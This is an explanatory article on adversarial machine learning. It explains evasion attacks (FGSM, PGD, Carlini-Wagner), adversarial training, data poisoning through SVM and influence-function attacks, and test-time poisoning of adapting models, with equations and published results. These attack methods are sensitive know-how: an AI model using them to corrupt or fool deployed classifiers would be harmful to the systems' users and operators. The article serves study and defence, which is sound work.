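# Evasion, data poisoning and attacks through unlabelled test inputs in machine learning

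## What can an attacker on a machine-learning system control?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as a photograph, an email or a computer file, to one of several classes. Most of the literature on making classifiers give wrong answers deals with two attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at deployment so that a trained model misclassifies it. In data poisoning, the attacker alters or adds training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly.

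*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that seems to be neither evasion nor data poisoning. It targets test-time adaptation (TTA), a family of methods that adjust a trained model during deployment, using only the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. Such a system often processes its inputs in batches, and one batch may hold inputs from several users. An attacker who adds a few crafted inputs to a batch can make the model misclassify the benign (unaltered) inputs that other people submitted. This is usually called test-time poisoning, but whether it is a kind of data poisoning is disputed.

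The three attacks differ mainly in what the attacker can control and when. The differences are easiest to see by following a classifier from training to deployment.

### From labelled data to a deployed model

A developer begins with a training set, a collection of inputs each of which carries a label giving the right answer. For a spam filter this might be a large pile of emails, each marked as spam or as legitimate. The model is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, and a large neural network has millions or billions of them. Training means choosing values for these numbers, and for that the developer needs a score. The score is the loss, which is high when the model's answer is far from the label and low when it is close. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the task as

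$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its label, $\ell$ the loss, and $F$ the set of functions the developer considers. Training picks the function in $F$ with the smallest total loss over the training examples. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

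Nobody can try every function, so the developer goes downhill instead. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

where $L$ is the loss over some or all of the examples and $\eta$ is the step size. If the derivative for one parameter is 2 and the step size is 0.01, that parameter falls by 0.02. Thousands of such steps make a trained model. The same calculus works for anything on which the loss depends. An attacker can hold the parameters still and ask how the loss changes with the pixels of an image, and most of the attacks in this literature start from that question.

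The procedure assumes stationarity, which means that the data the model receives later come from the same distribution as its training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) observe in *The security of machine learning* that an attacker with some control over either set of data can easily break this assumption, and they consider this problem central to the field. The assumption can also fail without an attacker, as when a model trained on pictures taken in clear weather is given pictures taken in snow. TTA is designed to cope with this kind of shift.

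*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2 E2025, divides the life of a predictive model into a training stage and a deployment stage. In deployment, the model makes predictions on new data, which has no labels because the model's job is now to supply them. In the simplest arrangement, the model is frozen, meaning that its parameters and internal statistics no longer change with the inputs it receives. Its prediction for one person's photograph then depends on that photograph alone, so a stranger's photograph cannot affect it.

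Many systems keep learning while in use. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues described online learning systems, some of which take in continuous streams of unlabelled points, "so that training is an ongoing process". They also gave a more general form of the minimization above, in which the labels may be missing. They warned that because an online learner changes its prediction function over time, an adversary has the opportunity to shape the change.

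### Where outsiders' data gets in

The training set is the first thing an attacker may be able to control. Developers gather examples from public sources, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which an attacker of limited means could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. Labels are a separate target, since they may come from someone other than the person who supplied the example. For example, an antivirus company may accept a suspicious file from anyone and then use its own signatures to label it.

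Retraining gives attackers a third opening, and it accounts for the documented incidents, of which Vassilev and colleagues list three. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it in real time from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail in an attempt to mistrain its spam filter. And someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. In all three cases the attackers acted after the model's first release and used a channel open to ordinary users. Security engineers still treat this opening as a current threat. *WAPP* (2026), which concerns a web firewall that learns from live traffic which requests to allow, counts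 that traffic as part of the attack surface.

Finally there are the inputs at deployment. Anyone who may use the system may submit these, and on a frozen model they pass through and leave no trace. (Attackers can also tamper with a model's parameters or its source code. Those attacks matter, but they need a different sort of access.)

### What the attacker knows and wants

Attackers differ in what they know about a system as well as in what they can access. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture (the layout of the network) and its hyperparameters (settings such as the step size). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters,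 or the parameters but not the training data. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but Vassilev and colleagues defend them as a way to test a system against the worst case.

The terms white-box and grey-box are not used consistently. Wu and colleagues call their setting white-box because the attacker knows the model's parameters, but that attacker has no access to the training data, which by NIST's examples would make the setting grey-box. *SoK* (2026), a systematization of attacks by colluding adversaries, avoids this problem by treating knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data separately. Knowledge of the model matters for comparing the three attacks, so the terms refer only to that here. A white-box attacker knows the current model in full, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as the parameters it started from, and a black-box attacker can only submit inputs.

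The word "targeted" also has more than one meaning. In writing on evasion, it often means only that the attacker picks a specific wrong answer rather than accepting any wrong answer. In the tradition of Barreno and colleagues, it means that the attacker cares about a particular input, while an indiscriminate attacker wants failures across a broad class of inputs. Wu and colleagues combine the two senses. Their targeted attack forces a chosen wrong label on a chosen input, and their indiscriminate attack raises the error rate on all the benign inputs in the batch. This pairing is the most useful here because it takes into account both which inputs are attacked and which answer the attacker wants. The natural measure for a targeted attack is the success rate, meaning the share of attempts that produce the attacker's chosen answer, and for an indiscriminate attack it is the error rate on benign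 inputs.

### Sorting attacks by their influence on learning

The older of the two main classifications, which Barreno and colleagues introduced in 2006 and refined in 2010, has three axes. The first is whether the attacker influences what the model learns. Causative attacks do so through control over training data, while exploratory attacks leave training alone and exploit errors the trained classifier already makes. The second axis separates attacks on integrity, which get harmful inputs past the classifier, from attacks on availability, which make the system unusable, usually by causing it to block legitimate inputs. The third runs from targeted to indiscriminate attacks, and Barreno and colleagues treat it as a spectrum. Two options on each axis give eight classes.

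Barreno and colleagues illustrated the scheme in 2010 with a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | The attacker sends harmless emails built from the words of a planned spam; the filter retrains on them and later lets the spam through | The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words; the filter retrains on it and starts to block normal mail |
| **Exploratory** | The attacker rewrites a spam, for instance with less common synonyms, until the filter passes it | The attacker forges a victim's return address on a spam campaign, and bounces and angry replies bury the victim's inbox |

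The bottom right cell is unusual because the filter in that example makes no mistake, since the bounces and replies really are not spam. Barreno and colleagues noted that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself were uncommon, and suspected that an attacker without control over learning would find easier ways to deny service. This is roughly what one would expect with a frozen model, since an outsider has very little influence over the answers other people receive.

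Barreno and colleagues also described the two kinds of attack as games, which makes the timing explicit. In the exploratory game, the defender picks a learning algorithm $H$, a training set $X$ arrives, and the algorithm produces a classifier $f = H(X)$. The attacker's procedure then uses any available information about $X$ and $f$ to determine the evaluation data $E$, on which the defender's errors are counted. In the causative game, the attacker also influences $X$. In both games, $f$ is fixed before $E$ exists within a single round. They allow for repeated rounds and for periodic retraining on old and new data, but they assume that the learner can get the true labels of its training data. A model that adapts to an unlabelled batch and then classifies that same batch does not fit this order well.

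Later papers kept these terms. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which presents an early attack on a standard type of classifier, divides attacks into causative and exploratory, and *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) still describes exploratory attacks as attacks on the evaluation data.

### Sorting attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge

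The broader NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal (to break availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy), capabilities and knowledge. It lists six capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of testing data, control of source code, query access and "label limit".

Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks as "adversarial attacks during the training stage of the ML algorithm", when a model learns parameters that minimize its error against an objective based on training data. In data poisoning, one type of poisoning attack, the adversary "controls a subset of the training data" by inserting or modifying samples. Evasion attacks happen at deployment, when the adversary tries to generate adversarial examples. An adversarial example is "a modified testing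 sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" of the model. Vassilev and colleagues add that the attacker can often make the model assign the sample to any chosen class with only a minimal change.

Backdoor attacks span both training and deployment. The attacker plants a hidden trigger during training and presents it at deployment, and so needs control of both kinds of data. Models that read a set of labelled examples when making a prediction, without changing their weights, are a newer complication. For these models, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes "context-time" attacks, which tamper with the labelled examples, from "test-time" attacks, which modify the item to be classified.

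NIST calls "label limit" a capability, though it means that the attacker does not control the labels of the training samples. Ordinary poisoning assumes that the attacker does control them. The simplest version is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels. Clean-label poisoning assumes that the attacker supplies the example and somebody else labels it, as with the antivirus company above. Vassilev and colleagues consider this a realistic threat model. They also write that data poisoning applies to all learning paradigms, and their targeted poisoning attacks include some on semi-supervised learning in which the adversary corrupts a small fraction of the unlabelled training data. So an attacker who supplies no labels can still be a poisoner in NIST's sense, provided that the data are training data.

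### The comparison that Wu and colleagues drew

Wu and colleagues describe an attacker whose malicious inputs are processed in the same batch as the victim's. Evasion attacks perturb test data to cause mispredictions, whereas these malicious samples "can target benign and unperturbed data". Data poisoning requires injecting malicious data into the training samples, but Wu and colleagues "only assume access to unlabeled test data", which they think makes their attack easier to carry out in the real world. According to an appendix, users are safe from evasion if nobody distorts their input, and developers are safe from poisoning if their training data come from a reliable source and stay secure, but neither precaution stops this attack. The appendix adds that people are less likely to monitor test data than training data.

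This claim needs testing, and some parts of it are more secure than others. The contrast with evasion looks sound on NIST's definitions, but it needs careful wording because the attacker Wu and colleagues describe does alter test inputs. The attacker alters only their own inputs, to make the model give a wrong answer on someone else's. The contrast with poisoning is weaker, because it depends on whether a batch that a model adapts to before answering should count as training data. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, call the same kind of attack "test-time data poisoning". The contrast also makes access to training data sound harder to get than it was for the people who attacked Gmail's filter by sending email.

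The word "only" covers what the attacker has to submit but not what they have to know. In Wu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows the model's parameters just before adaptation and can read the other users' inputs in the batch. Wu and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example of such an attacker. Experiments are needed to show how much of the damage remains when the attacker is an ordinary user, who sees neither the parameters nor the other inputs.

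## How does an evasion attack work, and whose predictions does it change?

An evasion attack on a frozen model changes only the prediction for the input that the attacker altered. The attacker's method consists mostly of computing gradients, and test-time poisoning uses much the same method to change the predictions for other people's inputs.

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on linear spam filters to 2004, and they credit two groups with independently discovering in 2013 how to find adversarial examples by following a gradient. Much of the research since then has used images. Images suit gradient methods because a pixel's brightness can change very slightly, whereas an altered spam email must remain readable and an altered malicious program must still run.

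### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose a model correctly classifies an image $x$ as $y$. The attacker wants to raise the loss, so they compute its gradient with respect to the pixels, $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. If they add a small change $\delta$ to the image, the loss becomes approximately

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker also wants the change to be hard to see, and one way to ensure this is to set a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far any single pixel may move. They can then treat each term of the sum separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice for that pixel is $+\varepsilon$, and if it is negative, the best choice is $-\varepsilon$. Only the sign of $g_i$ matters. This gives

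$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

which is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs only one gradient computation. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can compute the loss for that answer instead and subtract the step.

Changes too small to notice can flip a classifier's answer, and a linear model shows how. Such a model might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results, answering "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The attacker moves every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, so a picture that scored 1 now scores −1. If the classifier turns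 scores into probabilities with the logistic function, its probability for "cat" falls from 73% to 27%.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the pixels' contributions mostly cancel. Their sum would typically be around 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. In general, if there are $n$ pixels and the average size of a weight is $m$, the attacker shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The attacker can therefore shift the score more in higher-resolution images, even with the same limit on each pixel.

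Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s had 1.6% error on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones. A shallow softmax model, a simple classifier for all ten digits, reached 99.9% error. A deeper maxout network, which normally misclassified fewer than 1% of digits, misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the full brightness range would be unreasonable on a photograph, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it is acceptable for MNIST because each pixel is in effect either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits easily. They also changed a large network's classification of a photograph with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

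The linear argument is exact for logistic regression, but for deep networks it was a hypothesis. The idea was that designers make networks behave nearly linearly so that they are easy to train, and that this also makes them easy to attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found some support for this: the network's score for the wrong class rose almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception. Both could be true, and the attack works either way.

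### Projected gradient descent

The linear approximation is only good close to $x$. After one full-sized step the gradient may point somewhere else, and a single step cannot correct for that. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of one step, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which pulls any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. (The name is slightly confusing because the attacker is climbing the loss. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

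Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied this attack closely in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On MNIST, they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3, started from a random point within the allowed range and took 40 steps of 0.01. Without the projection, those steps could move a pixel 0.4 from its starting value, so the projection does constrain the attack.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether a luckier starting point would lead to a much more damaging image by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of test images. The attacks ended at many different images, but the losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. This is a useful working assumption, but it rests on experiments with particular networks and nobody has proved it. It is also little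 help in judging a network whose gradients are useless to the attacker.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and make the loss as large as possible. The Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the wrong answer it wants, call it $t$, and looks for the smallest change that produces it. In the version that measures size by ordinary Euclidean distance, the attacker minimizes

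$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; -\kappa\right)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the network's logit for class $i$, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. The inner difference is the margin by which the highest other logit exceeds that of the target class $t$. If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 5, the margin is 2. With $\kappa = 0$, the term falls to zero once the two logits are equal, and the optimizer then works only on making the change smaller. With a larger $\kappa$, the optimizer keeps raising the target's logit relative to the others until the network misclassifies the input with high confidence.

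There is a practical difficulty, which is that every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping the pixels after each step interferes with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner avoid clipping by a change of variables. They write the altered image as

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$$

and optimize over $w$. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, any value of $w$ gives a valid image.

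The attacker still has to choose $c$, which sets how much weight the attack gives to causing a wrong answer relative to keeping the change small. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but it changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimization steps in each. This makes the attack far slower than FGSM, though no run took more than a few minutes. They also compared seven candidates for $f$. The best gave changes about a third the size of those from the worst, cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly used.

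They aimed the attack at defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. In this defence, the developer trains one network, then trains a second network of the same shape using the first one's output probabilities as labels. During training, both networks divide their logits by a "temperature" such as 100 before the softmax. The developer removes this division when the second network is put into use. The defence's creators had reported that it cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to 0.5%, and Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it also worked against FGSM.

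Carlini and Wagner showed why these results were misleading. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. They measured an increase in the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. Once the developer removes the division, the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The earlier attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow, even though adversarial examples still existed. In an earlier paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner had shrunk the logits back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and fooled a distilled MNIST network on 96.4% of images.

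The full attack avoids the problem by working directly on the logits. It succeeded on every image Carlini and Wagner tried, on both distilled and undistilled networks. Distillation did force the attacker to make somewhat larger changes. The average Euclidean distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Carlini and Wagner judged that distillation added almost no value, which seems fair, since it was supposed to stop nearly every attack and stopped none of theirs, and they could not tell the altered CIFAR-10 images from the originals by eye.

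Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have since got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and, in a separate study, thirteen other defences. They recommend testing any new defence with attacks designed specifically to beat it.

### What the attacker needs to know

All three attacks as described are white-box, because computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attacker without them has two main options. One is to attack a surrogate model, which the attacker holds and uses in place of the target, because the resulting images often fool the target too. The other is to query the target repeatedly and use its answers to estimate how to change the image. Some of these query methods need the model's confidence scores, and others need only its final labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

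An attack is somewhat less effective when the attacker lacks full knowledge of the target model. Mądry and colleagues attacked a hardened CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when they used the network's own gradients, but only to 64.2% when they used those of an independently trained copy. Even with the copy, the attacker still had a fair amount of knowledge, including the network's architecture and training method.

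### Adversarial training and how well it works now

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The attacker looks for the change within the limit that does the most harm, and the developer looks for model parameters that minimise that harm. In practice, the developer runs an attack on each batch of training images and then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images.

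Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on original digits and FGSM-altered ones, giving the two equal weight. Its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size lowered the error only to 86.2% at best. But the 17.9% figure covers only the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when $\varepsilon$ is large, networks trained on FGSM examples can overfit to them and have no robustness against PGD.

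Training against PGD worked better. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, their network kept 45.8%. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a similar network with ordinary training. The method also needs more computation, because seven steps of PGD add seven gradient computations to every training step. It needs larger networks too, since small ones trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image.

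Researchers have improved on these figures and now have a more reliable way to measure them, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each model. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey, reports that when AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models, most were more than ten percentage points less robust than first reported. A public leaderboard, RobustBench, now ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each of three image collections. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

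| | Limit per pixel | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is a large improvement on 45.8%, especially as AutoAttack is a harder test than the one Mądry and colleagues used. But the best model is still wrong on a quarter of these small photographs when an attacker can change each pixel's value by up to about 3% of its range. The last column somewhat overstates the accuracy lost by making models robust, because the best ordinary models often have better architectures. When Bunzel matched architectures on ImageNet, the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average, against 17.9 points when he compared them with the best ordinary model. He also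 notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so there may be newer, better models that aren't listed there.

These results also cover only one kind of change. A network that resists small changes to every pixel may do badly against large changes to a few pixels. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at twenty strengths. Under the worst of these attacks, accuracy fell below random guessing. This test is very demanding, but a real attacker can choose the type of attack.

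Two alternatives to adversarial training offer mathematical guarantees. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which provably stays the same under changes up to a certain Euclidean size. Formal verification tries to prove that no allowed change alters the answer, but it does not scale well to large networks. Vassilev and colleagues list both alongside adversarial training as the defences that have held up, and conclude that resisting evasion while maintaining accuracy "remains an open problem".

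It is less clear how much of this matters outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 inputs that a commercial detector of phishing webpages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than with gradients. This suggests that real attackers often do not need any of the methods above. The study cannot show that nobody uses them, though, because it would have missed an optimized attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

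### Why the damage stays with the altered input

Carlini and Wagner write a neural network as a function $F(x) = y$ and leave the parameters out of the notation, because in their work the model is fixed. That small convenience contains the main limit on evasion. Even when a frozen model processes a batch of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together, it computes each answer $F(x_i; \theta)$ from $x_i$ and $\theta$ alone. For any other input $x_j$ in the batch,

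$$\frac{\partial F(x_i; \theta)}{\partial x_j} = 0$$

Suppose an attacker wants to change the model's prediction on a victim's photograph $x_i$ but can edit only their own photograph $x_j$. If they run FGSM, the gradient with respect to every pixel of $x_j$ is zero, so the attack leaves the photograph unchanged. More steps, a better objective or full knowledge of the parameters will not help, because the prediction on $x_i$ does not depend on $x_j$. This holds only if the parameters and internal statistics stay the same whatever the batch contains, a condition that TTA breaks.

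A black-box attacker may send a frozen model a thousand queries while searching for an adversarial example without changing the answer the model gives the next user. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model when added to most images. It saves the attacker from computing a new change for each image, but it can change the prediction for a victim's image only if someone adds the pattern to that image.

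Evasion can harm people other than the attacker. Spam that gets past a filter is a nuisance to its recipient, and a malicious program disguised so that a detector classifies it as harmless hurts the person who runs it. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks it ran for US state workforce agencies, by people who used masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures to claim unemployment benefits. Successful claims would have been paid from public funds. In each of these cases, though, the model's wrong prediction is about the input that the attacker submitted.

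Road signs are a harder case. Researchers have made image classifiers misread signs by putting black and white stickers on them. If an attacker did this on a public road, the victim's own car would photograph the sign, submit the image to the model and get the wrong prediction. Wu and colleagues remark that users are safe from evasion if nobody distorts their input. That is true here but not much comfort, because a driver cannot inspect every sign in advance. Still, the photograph is not a benign input in the sense that matters for test-time poisoning, since the attacker altered what the camera saw. A second car running the same frozen model would classify a clean sign as well as it did before.

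## How does data poisoning work, and what access does it need?

Data poisoning changes what a model learns, so it can change the model's answers on unaltered inputs, including inputs from people the attacker knows nothing about. The attacker needs a way to get data into the training set before the developer trains or retrains on it. Control of the labels helps but is not essential. Knowledge of the model is not essential either, although the early gradient-based attacks relied on a great deal of it.

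### An optimization inside an optimization

An evasion attacker asks how the loss changes with the pixels of an input while the parameters stay fixed. A poisoner cannot treat the parameters as fixed, because the victim will train on whatever the attacker supplies. If $D$ is the clean training set and $P$ is the poison, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{P} \; A(\hat\theta(P)) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(P) = \arg\min_\theta L(D \cup P, \theta)$$

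$A$ measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. In an indiscriminate attack, it might be the average loss on ordinary test inputs, and in a targeted attack, the probability of a chosen wrong answer on a chosen input. Choosing $P$ to maximize $A$ is a bilevel optimization problem, meaning one optimization inside another, because the attacker has to train a model on each candidate for $P$ to evaluate it.

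Trying candidates one at a time is hopeless if training takes a week, so attackers look for a gradient. For a poisoned input $x_p$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dA}{dx_p} = \left(\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta A(\hat\theta)$$

The gradient of $A$ with respect to the parameters is easy to compute, but it is difficult to compute $d\hat\theta/dx_p$, which describes how the trained parameters change when one training input changes.

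*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes a poisoning attack on support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible, and only the training points on or inside the margin affect the boundary's position. As long as the same points stay on the margin, the boundary moves smoothly when the attacker moves a poisoned point, and a set of linear equations gives the rate. The attacker copies an example of one class, gives it the other class's label, and then shifts it step by step in the direction that most increases the SVM's loss on a separate set of 500 examples, updating the SVM after every step.

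They tested this on pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training examples. In the runs they show, a single poisoned digit raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling a random digit did some damage, but the optimized digits did much more. The optimization also changed how the digits looked, and a 7 labelled "1" gradually straightened until it resembled a 1.

One example in 100 is a large share of a training set. This attacker also chose the label and knew all the training data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov called that knowledge "generally, an unrealistic assumption" and suggested that a real attacker could instead use a surrogate training set from the same source.

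### How much does one training example matter?

Working out how one example affects the training of a neural network requires a more general method. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took one from statistics, where researchers had used it since the 1970s to find data points with an unusually large effect on a fitted model. They mainly wanted to explain predictions by tracing them back to training examples, but an attacker can use the same formula to decide which examples to change.

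Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$, the gradient of the total must again be zero:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, $\theta_\varepsilon$ is close to $\hat\theta$, and a linear approximation of the gradient around $\hat\theta$ is good enough. Since $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero, this leaves

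$$H(\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives

$$\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The loss on a test example changes by its own gradient multiplied by this shift. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on the loss at $z_{\text{test}}$:

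$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

If this is positive, giving $z$ more weight makes the model do worse on the test example. Training examples that the model fits badly have large gradients, so they tend to have more influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for all the other training data. In directions where the average loss is nearly flat, the other examples constrain the parameters only weakly, so one example can move them a long way.

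A model with a single parameter $\theta$ and loss $\frac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$ shows how good the approximation is. Its training data are 100 numbers whose mean is 0. The average loss is smallest when $\theta$ is the mean, so $\theta$ starts at 0. An attacker then adds the number 10. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so $H = 1$, and the gradient at the new point is $\theta - x = -10$. Adding a point to a set of 100 gives it weight $\varepsilon = 1/100$, so the formula gives a shift of $0.01 \times 10 = 0.100$. The true new mean is $10/101$, or about 0.099.

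For a test point at −1, the predicted rise in loss is also 0.100, and the actual rise is 0.104. But the approximation is accurate only for small changes. If the attacker adds 100 copies of the number 10, the formula predicts a mean of 10, but the true mean is 5.

Koh and Liang derive a second version for an attacker who changes an existing training input. The loss at the test example changes with the pixels of $z$ in proportion to

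$$I_{\text{pert}}(z, z_{\text{test}})^\top = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L$ describes how the training example's gradient changes with each of its pixels. The result has one number per pixel, like the gradient in an evasion attack, and the attacker uses it in the same way:

$$x \leftarrow \Pi\left(x + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(I_{\text{pert}}(z, z_{\text{test}}))\right)$$

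This poisoning attack uses projected gradient descent, but the gradient is of the loss on someone else's test image with respect to the pixels of a training image. That gradient would be zero if the model were frozen. Here the model is trained on the image, so changing its pixels changes the parameters and therefore the loss on the test image.

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the matrix. They need only the product of its inverse with one vector, which they approximate through a series of calculations, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

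### Changing a dog into a fish

Koh and Liang tried the attack on a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. They took Inception v3, a large pretrained image network, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer on 900 photographs of each animal. The classifier got 591 of 600 test photographs right. They then tried to make it misclassify each of these 591 by altering only training photographs. For each one, they ran 100 steps of the attack and retrained the last layer after every step.

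Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 predictions separately, using a different altered version of the training set each time. Altering one of the 1,800 training photographs flipped the targeted prediction in 335 cases (57%). Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. In another test, they targeted 30 photographs of one dog together and flipped 16 of them by altering a single training image. That image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image.

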